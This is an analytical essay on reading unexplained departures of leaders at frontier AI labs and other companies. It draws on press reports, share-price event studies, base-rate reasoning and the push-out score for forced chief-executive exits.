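# How outsiders should interpret unexplained leadership changes at frontier AI labs

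## What outsiders learn when a leader leaves an AI lab

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, lose chief executives, chief scientists and heads of safety fairly often. The public explanation ranges from a full account to almost nothing. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, announced that he would leave at the end of the year to found a company. He named the research programme he would continue there in a post quoted by Channels TV (2025), and the Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun to leave Meta* (2025) reported him saying that Meta would be a partner. Outsiders could check his account within months, because by March 2026 the company existed and had raised $1.03 billion, as Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported. That same month Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's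 Qwen models, wrote on X: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Lin gave no reason in the post, which Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) reproduced.

Rumours spread at once that Alibaba had pushed Lin out, but Cheng wrote in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* that the Chinese outlet 36Kr had confirmed that Lin himself handed in a resignation on March 3. At an emergency meeting the next day, colleagues pressed management about a reorganisation, hiring quotas and a shortage of computing power. Any of these might have led Lin to leave, but nobody established that one did, and none concerned safety. LeCun's account also had gaps, even if the reason he gave was true. It came as Meta was cutting roughly 600 AI jobs and after the company had recruited Alexandr Wang to help lead a new "superintelligence" team.

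Lin's exit is an unexplained departure, meaning one for which the company and the person leaving give no reason, or a reason too vague to check. Such exits often come with a governance shock, which is a sudden change in who runs or oversees a company, such as a dismissal, a resignation, a board upheaval or the closing of an oversight team. Either can also happen without the other, as when a board fully explains why it dismissed a chief executive, or a researcher with no formal power leaves without giving a reason.

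Sometimes outsiders can't be sure that a leader has left at all. In March, rumours named Zhou Hao, a researcher from Google DeepMind, as Lin's replacement. In November, an online publisher reported that Zhou had also left. Alibaba's Qwen team called the story a fabrication, pointed out that it had Zhou's name wrong and promised to sue, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief's departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). A company's denial is not independent proof, but Alibaba would gain little from a false one, since Zhou could refute it with a single post.

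### Who the outsiders are

Outsiders here are people with a stake in a lab but no access to its internal records. Investors have to decide whether to hold, sell or demand a lower price, often within hours and based only on the wording of the announcement. Business customers decide whether to build a product on the lab's models or pay for a second supplier. They can usually wait some weeks, and may care about continuity as much as safety. Job candidates are deciding whether to commit years of work to the lab, but they can question their future colleagues. Officials decide whether to request documents, open an inquiry or demand tests. Where the law lets them compel answers, a weak signal may be enough to justify asking questions, but hardly enough to justify punishment.

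Citizens have to judge how worried to be and what to ask of the people they elect, and they do hear about departures. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of human extinction. But Coxon had given a reason, and chief executives added to the attention by calling for a slowdown during the same days, so the episode is a poor guide to how citizens interpret unexplained departures.

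Outsiders need different amounts of evidence for different decisions. A one-in-ten chance that something is badly wrong might be enough for an official to send a letter or a job candidate to ask an awkward question in an interview, but not for a customer to switch suppliers.

### No reason, a formula, or a fault without facts

Some leaders give no reason for leaving, and a few say they have none. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving for no specific reason, after long thought. Lü (2026) reported this for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, a headline that refers to a widening rift between commerce and safety. Lü pointed out that OpenAI had earlier closed the team Achiam led and moved him to a post with no power to review products before launch. The headline may be right, but it is Lü's inference and not something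 Achiam had said.

More often, the announcement gives a stock reason. Brunswick Group, which advises companies on communications, lists the familiar ones in *How to say goodbye*: other opportunities, personal reasons, more time with the family. In Personnel Today's *Executive departures and public statements*, the employment lawyer Charles Wynn-Evans explained why readers can doubt each one. They wonder which opportunities, or whose health, and "having achieved their objectives" is unconvincing after a short tenure. Whether the executive later takes up something new is only weak evidence about the stated reason, because most people who leave a job do something else afterwards, including those the board pushed out.

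In the third kind of announcement, the company names a fault but withholds the facts. In July 2018 the bookseller Barnes & Noble said it had dismissed its chief executive, Demos Parneros, for violations of company policy, but did not say which policies. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a lack of candour and gave no example. Readers of such a statement learn that the board or a superior forced the exit, which silence and formulas conceal, but they are left to guess what it was about.

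Parneros complained in court that readers would guess he had committed sexual misconduct, Publishers Weekly reported. Barnes & Noble's board did not publicly accuse him of sexual harassment and bullying until after he sued. Parneros argued that Len Riggio, the company's chairman, had engineered his dismissal on false pretences after a planned sale of the company fell through. The two sides settled in October 2020 on confidential terms, and their joint statement, printed in Locus' *Barnes & Noble Legal News* (2020), records no court finding of wrongdoing. After two years of litigation, outsiders still could not tell which of the two conflicting accounts was true.

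### Why companies and leavers keep quiet

Much of this silence is routine legal caution. Jennifer Sandberg, a partner at the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, advises clients to be as "vanilla" as possible when they explain a termination, because even a brief accusation can lead to a lawsuit. Barnes & Noble's announcement about Parneros gave almost no detail, but it still drew a defamation claim that earlier filings put at roughly $70 million. The judge dismissed the claim because the statement was substantially true, but only after the company had paid to defend itself.

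Giving a more detailed explanation increases the legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury describes a case in which the head of a Washington foundation, explaining to a peer why she had dismissed a vice-president, allegedly called her "toxic" and said that two-thirds of the staff would otherwise have left. In May 2023 a federal appeals court, taking the allegations as true for the purpose of its ruling, let the defamation claim proceed and treated the remark about two-thirds of the staff as a plain assertion of fact. The checkable claims in an explanation would help outsiders most, but they are also the ones a court can most easily hold against the speaker.

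Legal privilege also gives companies a reason to say little. American law gives some protection to good-faith remarks among people who share an interest in the matter, but Pillsbury warns that this protection may not cover remarks to anyone outside the organisation. A company that publishes part of its lawyers' findings from an investigation may also lose the right to keep the rest confidential.

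According to Wynn-Evans, a departing leader and the employer negotiate the public reason for the exit, and the wording depends on their relative bargaining strength and on which version each considers most advantageous. An agreed statement is therefore more like a contract clause than testimony. The leader may also have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the employer, as many people leaving OpenAI did before 2024.

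Departing leaders have their own reasons to withhold an explanation, including privacy and future employment. "Personal reasons" can hint at illness and so hurt the next job application, Wynn-Evans notes, which makes a bare announcement attractive to both the person and the firm. Parneros said that the accusation against him had made him "virtually unemployable". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once proposed that listed companies give the reason for a top officer's departure in their Form 8-K, the notice in which they must promptly report major events. Commenters objected that this would expose matters such as ill health and invite defamation suits. In 2004 the SEC called these concerns valid and dropped the proposed requirement, but it did require companies to describe the disagreement when a director resigns over company policy.

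Unstated reasons for leaving are often ordinary too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that researchers move between labs for pay, shares ahead of a possible stock market listing, computing power and a say in what gets built. Two of Google's best-known researchers left for rivals, Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic. Someone who leaves for a rival's larger offer has little to gain by saying so publicly.

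Brunswick Group warns that vagueness can look dishonest and give a departure "the scent of scandal", and Wynn-Evans says new posts and genuine retirements are straightforward to announce. Together, these suggest that companies stay vague more often when something is awkward. That seems right to me, but the awkward matter could be an illness, a quarrel about hiring quotas, a harassment complaint or a suppressed safety test. Both sources also sell advice, and neither counted cases.

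### What "safety conditions" consist of

Outsiders want to know whether safety conditions inside the lab are good or have got worse. Safety conditions are the staff, computing power, authority, testing and candour that a lab gives to preventing harm from its models. It helps to consider the five separately, since a departure may affect only one.

Staffing is the easiest to observe from outside, including how many people work on preventing harm, who leads them, and how long a vacancy lasts. Computing power is much harder to observe because outsiders cannot directly see what share of its chips a lab uses for safety research, though the lab could publish the figure and an auditor could confirm it.

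Authority means who can delay or stop a release, and to whom that person reports. Outsiders can see some changes in authority when a lab reorganises. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, was leaving. The merger is better established than any guess about Heidecke's motives. Its effect on the safety team's authority is less clear, because a team inside the research division might gain influence over how models are built but lose the independence to object to them. To settle that, an outsider would need to know who had the final say on releases before the merger and who has it now.

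Testing covers which dangers the lab looks for before release, how long testers get, whether any testers come from outside and what the lab publishes. Candour is whether the lab's statements match what emerges later, so outsiders usually can't judge it until then. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a two-page letter about a world in peril. That same week Anthropic published a safety report that found its latest model had "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse", as Tech Brew's *One exit after another* noted. The letter drew more attention, but the report was more useful for judging Anthropic's testing.

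### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Suppose a café that normally opens on weekdays is shut one Tuesday, with no note on the door. Is it going out of business? Say that 10 of the town's 100 cafés are in serious financial trouble. That 10% is the base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant group before considering the details of a particular case. In a given month, suppose 6 of the 10 troubled cafés shut for a day without notice, and 18 of the 90 financially sound cafés do so for reasons such as a sick cook or a burst pipe.

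An unannounced closure is then three times as probable for a troubled café (60%) as for a sound one (20%). The figure of three is the likelihood ratio, which states how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Of the 24 cafés that shut without a note, 6 are in trouble, or 25%. The same answer comes from odds:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

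The odds that the café is in trouble start at 1 to 9, and the locked door multiplies them by 3, giving 3 to 9. This raises the probability of trouble from 10% to 25%, so the café is still probably fine. In a town where half the cafés were failing, the same locked door would raise the probability from 50% to 75%.

The likelihood ratio of silence depends as much on how often well-run labs leave senior departures unexplained as on how often troubled labs do. Ordinary reasons for silence matter because they raise the rate at well-run labs. If that rate were 60%, the ratio could not exceed 1 divided by 0.6, or about 1.7, even if troubled labs explained none of their departures. The 60% is invented, and an estimate for a real lab needs evidence on both rates.

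Commentary on departures often skips both. Tech Brew counted at least four prominent exits from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in that one week of February and concluded that they pointed to "a bigger ethical problem". The article acknowledges that turnover at big technology firms is normal, but it doesn't give the usual weekly number of senior departures from these three labs, so a reader cannot tell whether four is high. The circumstances of the exits also differed. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT and explained her objection in the *New York Times*. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, co-founders of xAI, posted friendly farewells, while Elon Musk, who runs the company, implied that he had pushed them out. Hitzig's article is evidence about one decision at OpenAI, and the xAI departures that week do not strengthen it.

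## How share prices respond when no reason is given

Investors in a listed company react to an unexplained departure within minutes by trading on their guesses about it. The change in share price therefore reflects how thousands of outsiders interpreted the news. Finance researchers have measured such changes for decades, but the studies below cover only the departures of chief executives, not those of chief scientists or heads of safety.

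### The event study

A raw price change is a poor measure of how investors took a piece of news, because most shares rise and fall with the whole market. An event study removes the market's part. The researcher first estimates how the company's shares normally move, using a stretch of trading before the event:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β (beta) is how far the share typically moves when the market moves by 1%, and α (alpha) is its average drift on a day when the market stands still. The 2021 study *CEO Turnovers* estimated both numbers from 250 days of trading that ended 20 days before the announcement, early enough to keep out most rumours of the exit. The researcher then subtracts the expected return from what happened:

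abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose a share with an α of zero and a β of 1.5 falls 2% on a day when the market rises 1%. Its expected return was +1.5%, so the abnormal return is −3.5%.

Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. With the announcement on day 0, a five-day CAR is:

CAR = AR(−2) + AR(−1) + AR(0) + AR(+1) + AR(+2)

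where AR is the abnormal return on each day. The earlier days catch leaks, and the later ones catch investors who took time to react. A longer window also lets in more unrelated news, such as quarterly results, so every choice of length is a compromise.

One company's CAR is noisy even in a short window, so researchers average over many companies, which largely cancels out unrelated good and bad news. They usually also report a t-statistic, which is the average divided by its likely sampling error. If departures had no effect on prices, chance would produce a t-statistic above 2 or below -2 about one time in 20.

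### Dismissals with and without a reason

*CEO Turnovers* classified 721 exits at US-listed companies as either voluntary (537) or forced (184). An exit counted as forced if the board or a superior brought it about, whatever the announcement said. As a group, the forced exits barely moved share prices. Their average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) was +0.6% over three days and −0.3% over five, and neither figure differs reliably from zero.

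That average combined opposite reactions. The study had price data for 181 of the forced exits and grouped them by the reason given in the company's official statement. It generally counted a leader's wish to "pursue other interests" as no clear reason.

| Reason in the company's statement | Exits | Average three-day CAR | Average five-day CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear reason | 70 | −0.7% | −3.2% |
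| Poor performance | 57 | +2.2% | +2.7% |
| Another reason, mainly misconduct or conflict with the board | 54 | +0.4% | +0.4% |

Over five days, shares did 4.7 percentage points worse after an unexplained dismissal than after an explained one, with a t-statistic of −3.25. About 4 points of the gap remained after controlling for the company's size, its earlier share performance and the chief executive's age and tenure. Part of the gap arises because investors welcomed the removal of chief executives who had done badly. But shares also did worse when the company gave no reason than when it admitted to misconduct or a boardroom quarrel. Investors may have suspected something worse than either, or disliked not knowing.

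In the three-day window, the penalty was too small to distinguish from chance, so most of it arose two days before the announcement or two days after. Leaks could explain the early part and research by analysts and reporters the late part, but the averages do not separate the two.

An investor still can't infer much from one company's share price reaction. The average and its t-statistic imply that five-day CARs after unexplained dismissals had a standard deviation, or typical spread around the average, of about 9.6 points (3.2 × √70 ÷ 2.80), three times the size of the average fall. If the CARs followed a bell curve, shares did better than expected after more than a third of these dismissals.

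A fall also reflects what investors feared, and they could have been wrong. The study's three-year returns are a partial check on their judgement. After a forced exit at a company that had been lagging the market, the shares beat a broad US index by 45% on average over that period. After a forced exit at a company that had been doing well, the shares trailed the index by 11%, though this was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Investors had initially reacted in the same directions, with five-day CARs of +1.0% and −3.4%. But these comparisons group companies by their earlier performance, so they cannot confirm that the companies that kept quiet had more to hide.

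### How much investors already knew

*CEO Turnover Announcements and Information Frictions* (2019) begins with two cases. In February 2006 the clothing company Phillips-Van Heusen announced a change of chief executive without giving a reason. Its shares fell 2% that day and kept falling for several more days. In July 2012 the software company Symantec announced that it had fired its chief executive, and its shares rose 13.5%.

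The paper explains such differences by what investors knew beforehand. If they could already see that the leader was doing badly, the shares should rise after a dismissal because investors learn that the board is fixing a known problem. If they could not see it, the shares should fall because investors learn from the dismissal that the company was in worse shape than they had believed.

To test this, the paper examined 750 changes of chief executive between 2004 and 2014 at companies in the S&P 1500, an index that covers about 90% of the value of the US stock market. It had no direct measure of the gap between what insiders and investors knew, so it used substitutes, including the number of analysts who followed the company, how far their profit forecasts missed or differed from one another, the company's size and its distance from the nearest large city. Shares did worse after forced exits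 when the gap was wide, but the gap made no difference after voluntary exits.

*Voluntary or Forced CEO Turnover?* (John, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which appears to be a later version of the same work, extended the sample to 1,419 announcements. It found that shares tended to fall after forced exits, particularly at companies whose insiders knew much more than investors. These companies often reported a forced exit as voluntary, and their shares then fell less.

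Outsiders can't inspect most of what a frontier lab does, so a lab is more like the companies with a wide gap between what insiders and outsiders know than like a retailer that dozens of analysts follow. If the pattern carried over, a lab would have more to lose than most companies from admitting that it had forced a leader out, and more to gain from making the exit sound better than it was. This is an extrapolation from ordinary listed companies.

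*CEO Turnover Announcements and Information Frictions* counted a departing chief executive under 60 as forced out unless the press reported death, ill health or another job, although later news could change the classification. The push-out score instead grades such signs from 0 to 10. Many unexplained exits by younger leaders would therefore have entered the paper's forced group by default, and part of the apparent share-price penalty for dismissal may be a reaction to the missing explanation. The paper also left out 110 cases in which an interim chief executive took over, on the grounds that the board had been caught by surprise, but these are among the exits that outsiders most need help interpreting.

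### Where the findings conflict

Researchers have not settled whether shares usually rise or fall when a chief executive leaves. According to the literature review in *CEO Turnover Announcements and Information Frictions*, Warner, Watts and Wruck (1988) found no average reaction, Huson, Malatesta and Parrino (2004) found a rise, and Ertugrul and Krishnan (2011) found a fall after some dismissals. Differences in what investors already knew could account for some of the disagreement, but the samples also come from different decades and classify departures differently.

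Results are inconsistent even for retirements. John and colleagues found a negligible reaction to voluntary exits, many of which are retirements. But Hansin Bilgili, Alan Ellstrand and two colleagues found that shareholders reacted negatively on average to 572 retirements at S&P 1500 companies from 2003 to 2012, according to the University of Arkansas. The reaction was worse when a founder retired, though less so if the founder stayed on the board. It was more favourable when the retiring leader had performed poorly, which is consistent with the results for dismissals in *CEO Turnovers*. Investors seem to mind losing a leader who was doing well, however the leader leaves.

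The evidence also conflicts on whether a company gains by saying little. In the sample of John and colleagues, share prices fell less when companies presented a forced exit as voluntary. In *CEO Turnovers*, they fell more when a dismissal had no clear reason. Both could be true if investors believed a plausible retirement story but suspected a dismissal when the company gave no reason. Like investors, the researchers depended on public information, so they would have counted the best-disguised dismissals as voluntary. The 70 unexplained exits are then the ones that were poorly disguised or not disguised at all, and their average fall is weak evidence about companies that hid a dismissal well.

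Between 1990 and 1995, many UK companies did not even tell the London Stock Exchange that their chief executive had left. These companies had poorer records than those that made an announcement, and they were more likely to fail later. In the terms of the café example, this silence had a likelihood ratio above 1 for later failure. It is better evidence of trouble than a fall in the share price, because it has been linked to what happened to companies and not just to what investors expected.

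But these companies disclosed neither the departure nor the reason for it, and the trouble that followed was financial. A company listed in the United States must now report such an exit in a Form 8-K.

When UK companies did announce a departure, their shares fell on average, most of all after a dismissal or a move to another job. The reaction also depended on whether the board named a replacement, so the American penalty for silence may partly reflect the lack of a successor. In *CEO Turnovers*, almost half of the forced exits came without a permanent successor, compared with 15% of the voluntary ones. The study controlled for successors who came from outside, but its comparison of explained and unexplained dismissals did not control for having no successor. A board that dismisses someone in a hurry may have neither a replacement nor an agreed explanation ready, and investors could be reacting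 to the lack of either.

### Nvidia, November 2026

Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that frontier labs use to train and run their models, although it is not a frontier lab. On November 12, 2026, it announced that Jensen Huang, its co-founder, had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) noted that the company's SEC filing gave no reason.

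The shares plunged 14% at the start of trading, according to Associated Press' *Wall Street shakes with swings for Nvidia and oil prices* (2026), while AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) put the fall at 13%. They recovered about two-thirds of that during the day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026) gives a closing price of $166.19, down 4.34%, on a day when the S&P 500 index of large US companies lost 0.35%. If Nvidia's shares normally moved one for one with the market, with an α of zero and a β of 1, the abnormal return was:

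−4.34% − (−0.35%) = −3.99%

At the open, when the S&P 500 was down nearly 1%, the same calculation would have given about −13%. Anyone who judged the news by the first few minutes of trading would have overstated the day's reaction threefold.

The choice of benchmark hardly matters for that one day. A β of 2 gives an abnormal return of −3.64%. An index of semiconductor companies fell 0.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Wall Street ends lower as Nvidia CEO resigns; US yields up* (2026), and subtracting that gives −3.84%. The choice matters much more over several days because the whole market was falling. The table adds the next three sessions, with figures from 金融界's *隔夜美股* (2026), Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

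| Session | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Abnormal return if β = 1 | Abnormal return if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | −4.34% | −0.35% | −3.99% | −3.64% |
| November 13 | −2.01% | −0.40% | −1.61% | −1.21% |
| November 16 | −4.12% | −1.92% | −2.20% | −0.28% |
| November 17 | −0.44% | −1.03% | +0.59% | +1.62% |
| CAR | | | −7.21% | −3.51% |

Doubling β halves the CAR. A proper event study would estimate β from earlier trading instead of assuming it. Its window would also have to end here, because Nvidia published its quarterly results after the close on November 17, and a longer window would mix investors' response to those results with their response to the resignation. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026) reported revenue of $115.8 billion, well above the roughly $109 billion that analysts expected.

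Even the one-day figure of −3.99% does not isolate the effect of Nvidia's silence, because the press had already reported the background. The Associated Press wrote that the shares had been sinking since the board announced an investigation into Huang's relationship with a woman suspected of being a Chinese government agent. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Fall 3.8% as Board Inquiry Draws Market Attention* (2026) reported that the shares were down 3.8% on the morning of Monday, November 9, while the S&P 500 was up 1.9%.

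EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares lost 12.75% over the whole week. The index gained 2.51%. The daily figures imply that Nvidia fell about 6.9% between Monday and Wednesday while the index rose about 3.3%, so roughly two-thirds of the week's fall relative to the index came before the company announced the resignation.

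Share prices respond only to the part of the news that investors did not expect:

reaction on the day = full effect of the event × (1 − probability that investors already gave it)

Suppose, to use invented figures, that investors expected Huang's exit to lower the share price by 20%, and by Wednesday night thought it 80% likely. The price would already have fallen by about 16 of those 20 points, and the announcement would remove only the last 4. Other pairs of figures would produce the same 4-point fall, so outsiders cannot tell from the day's fall how much investors thought the exit mattered.

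Investors also learned from Thursday's announcement that a founder had left both the company and its board, and that the company had no permanent successor. Each of these could lower the share price even if the company fully explained it. Meanwhile, shares of two rival chipmakers, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Broadcom, rose 5.86% and 5.54%, apparently because buyers were thinking about who would sell the next generation of chips.

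Huang's return on November 23 is a useful comparison. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that the board had turned down his offer to come back only days earlier. The board's chairman now called him "the right person to lead NVIDIA" and said that reinstating him was in the interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers. The board's investigation was still open. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% that day and the S&P 500 rose 4.7%, according to *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (Associated Press, 2026). That is an abnormal return of about +27% with a β of 1, or +22% with a β of 2.

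Huang returned, but investors got no fuller account of why he had resigned, so most of the jump probably reflects who would be running the company. This is not a clean test either, because other factors may have raised the share price. President Trump said his administration had assured Nvidia there were no national security concerns about the return, which may have settled one of investors' worries. Shares across the AI industry were also rebounding that day from a steep fall.

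### Harm to others, and labs without a share price

A share price reflects the profits investors expect a company to earn, marked down for delay and uncertainty. Commentary on Huang's exit dealt only with those subjects. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026) reported that HSBC had cut its price target for Nvidia from $360 to $170, and quoted an investor who thought Nvidia's financing of its customers was over. On the day of the resignation, Xinhua quoted a portfolio manager who expected buyers to switch if AMD or Google made better chips.

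A lab's share price reflects harm to third parties only if investors expect that harm to cost the lab money, through lawsuits, fines, new regulation or lost customers. Suppose a lab closes a safety team and saves $100 million a year, but adds a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would cost third parties $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million a year. If investors think courts would make the lab pay a tenth of the damage, the expected cost to shareholders is only $50 million a year. Closing the team then raises expected profit by $50 million a year, and the shares could rise on news that safety had worsened. The gap between the total harm and shareholders' losses would be wider in a very large disaster, because shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares.

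A fall in the price is just as ambiguous. If a board dismissed a chief executive for rushing out a dangerous model, investors might sell because they expected slower growth, even though the dismissal made the public safer.

Many departures have no price reaction to study because the lab is unlisted. Investors put a value on such a lab when it raises money or when its staff sell shares. Those occasions can be months apart, and much else changes in between. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, Alphabet, but Alphabet's price also depends on advertising and cloud computing, which could easily hide the effect of one researcher's exit.

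Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, as Associated Press' *Wall Street continues on losing streak as Dow drops 1,100 points* (2026) reported. The method in *CEO Turnovers* needs 250 trading days followed by a gap of 20 more, so researchers could not apply it to a departure from Anthropic until about December 2027. Before then, they would have to assume a β or estimate one from a shorter record. For Nvidia, the choice between a β of 1 and a β of 2 changed the four-day result by half.

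## How often a vague announcement hides a forced exit or an investigation

When a share price falls after a vague announcement, investors evidently suspect something, but they may be wrong. Checking their guesses requires knowing the reasons behind many such announcements, which companies seldom disclose, even years later. Some researchers count an exit as forced only if a press release or news report says the board fired the leader. Others also consider circumstantial evidence, such as age, length of service, severance pay and what the person did next. *Retired or Fired*, Tayan's summary of a 2017 paper with Ian Gow and David Larcker, reports that the resulting estimates of how often boards force out chief executives range from 3% to 40%.

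That range is too wide to give an outsider a useful base rate. Suppose a vague announcement were three times as likely after a forced exit as after a voluntary one. Someone who initially put the probability of a forced exit at 3% would raise it to about 8%, while someone who started at 40% would raise it to 67%.

### The push-out score

Daniel Schauber, a financial journalist who owns the research firm exechange, devised the push-out score to grade this uncertainty instead of labeling every exit either forced or voluntary. Analysts at the firm check nine criteria and add a point for each one that looks suspicious. If the company openly says it dismissed the leader, the score is 10 regardless of the other criteria.

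Tayan describes how the firm scored the chief executive of Snyder's-Lance, an American snack maker, who left in April 2017:

| Criterion | What looks suspicious | Snyder's-Lance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the announcement | An unusual format, or no statement from the leader | The news came inside the quarterly results release | 1 |
| Language | Little praise, regret or good wishes | Brief thanks and nothing warmer | 1 |
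| Age | Young for retirement | 57 | 1 |
| Notice | An abrupt exit | The leader had gone six days before the announcement | 1 |
| Tenure | A short time in the job | Four years, which raised no flag | 0 |
| Share price | A poor record | Poor | 1 |
| Official reason | Missing, vague or hard to believe | Flagged | 1 |
| Circumstances | Visible trouble at the company | A reference to "recent performance challenges" | 1 |
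| Succession | An interim or outside replacement | Interim | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **8** |

The firm treats a score of 8 or more as a forced exit, but Tayan calls dismissal likely, not certain, at that level. In March 2017 the restaurant chain El Pollo Loco announced in five sentences, without praise or thanks, that its chief executive was leaving "solely due to personal reasons". The departure scored 5, which Tayan takes to mean that forced and voluntary exits were about equally plausible.

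Some criteria are more informative than others, and they overlap, but adding up points doesn't account for either problem. A chief executive of 50 who falls seriously ill after two years in the job might leave at once, for undisclosed personal reasons, with only an interim successor in place. That departure would score five points for age, tenure, notice, reason and succession. If the company were also doing badly, the share price and the circumstances would bring the total to seven, even though nobody forced the executive out.

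Companies occasionally reveal later that an unexplained exit was forced. On August 13, 2024, Starbucks announced that its chief executive, Laxman Narasimhan, was "stepping down" immediately, and gave no reason. The exit met all nine criteria, according to exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025). The next day, Starbucks stated in a regulatory filing that it had terminated Narasimhan without cause, meaning that it was not accusing him of a breach that would justify dismissal under his contract. The filing also said that his departure did not result from any disagreement with the company. A board can evidently dismiss someone and still report no disagreement, so outsiders should take little reassurance from similar statements elsewhere. The high score was correct in this case, but exechange chose the example itself.

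### How many exits look forced

Larcker, Tayan and Edward Watts applied the scores to 1,399 departures of chief executives from 2017 to 2021 at companies in the Russell 3000, an index of the 3,000 largest companies listed in the United States. Board Agenda's *Most CEO resignations may be terminations* (2022) reported that 29% of the departures scored 8 to 10, 23% scored 0 to 2 and 48% fell in between. The headline goes further than these figures, since it would be true only if at least 44% of the ambiguous exits were also forced, and nobody knows how many were.

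The verb in a press release is usually weak evidence of whether an exit was forced. *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), the researchers' summary of their work, shows that "retired", "resigned" and "stepped down" each cover a wide range of scores. Only words such as "terminated" or "removed" clearly indicate a forced exit.

The firm's own count is larger and more recent, covering 2,705 departures from 2017 to 2025. Roughly 890 of them, about 33%, scored 8 or more. The yearly share rose from 18.7% in 2017 to a record 41.6% in 2024 and was 39.8% in 2025, so an outsider using the 2017 figure would start from less than half the current rate. The firm attributes the high rate in 2025 to boards wanting leaders who are ready for AI, but does not test that explanation.

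No reason at all appeared in 30.8% of the announcements. If so many companies say nothing about why a chief executive left, silence cannot be a rare symptom of scandal. The firm also published average scores for three familiar formulas:

| Stated reason | Share of departures | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| To pursue other opportunities | 4.8% | 7.6 |
| Personal reasons | 2.7% | 7.2 |
| To spend time with family | 1.4% | 5.7 |
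| All departures | 100% | 5.7 |

Exits explained by "more time with the family" scored no higher than the average departure, although many people read the phrase as code for a firing. The comparison is imprecise because it rests on fewer than 40 cases. Exits announced with the other two formulas look more suspicious, but a vague reason is itself one of the nine scoring criteria, so it could account for up to one point of their higher scores.

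Alleged misconduct accounted for 44 departures, or about 1.6%. Even if all 44 leaders were forced out, they would make up only about one in twenty forced exits. The true number of misconduct departures is probably higher, since a company that successfully concealed misconduct would have given another reason or none. In 14 of the 44 cases, the company cited a violation of its standards without specifying it, much as Barnes & Noble did with Demos Parneros.

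### Whether the scores are right

All these rates are inferences from public signs, because nobody at the firm attended the board meetings. Outsiders cannot recalculate the scores because the algorithm is proprietary. The firm also sells the scores, so it has a reason to present them as accurate.

Larcker, Tayan and Watts partly checked the scores by comparing them with shareholder returns. Boards should be more inclined to dismiss leaders whose companies have done badly, so high scores should follow poor returns. To avoid a circular result, they removed the share price from the score, which left a scale from 0 to 9. The pattern remained strong. In the three years before the announcement, shareholders had gained about 8% under chief executives with low scores and lost 42% under those with high scores, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Reading between the lines when CEOs abruptly 'step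 down'*.

Even with one criterion removed, the check is not independent, because a company whose shares have collapsed will usually also get a point for difficult circumstances. Companies chose an insider 89% of the time after a voluntary exit and 41% after a high-scoring one, but this comparison is not independent either, because appointing an outsider raises the score.

Leaders' later careers are better evidence, because the score's criteria do not include them. Becker's Hospital Review noted that chief executives with high scores more often took another post, invested or founded a company, while those with low scores more often retired or joined their old company's board. A new job after a supposed retirement is therefore a sign of a forced exit, but only a mild one, because the score gives a point for youth and younger people are more likely to keep working anyway.

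Together, the checks suggest that exits with high scores are forced more often than exits with low scores. They don't show that 8 is the right cutoff, and a different cutoff would change the share of exits counted as forced.

### Investigations the public did not know about

A leader may also leave before a problem becomes public, whether or not they are forced out. The SEC generally investigates companies in private, so a chief executive can know about an inquiry for months before investors do. An exit during that period is a quiet turnover because outsiders don't yet know about the investigation.

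*Jumping Ship* (Holzman, Kim and colleagues, 2024; revised August 2025) compared the dates of such investigations with the dates chief executives left. Departures were more frequent while the public was unaware of an inquiry. The extra departures came in the months before disclosure if the inquiry eventually became public, and shortly after it began if it never did.

The chief executives who left early seem to have protected their careers, since they found new posts as often as their peers from companies that the SEC had not investigated. Holzman and colleagues conclude that these leaders left to escape the damage that public accusations would do. The timing would also fit boards that learned of an inquiry and pushed the leader out before it became news. Either way, an outsider who looked for career damage as a sign of hidden trouble would have missed these cases.

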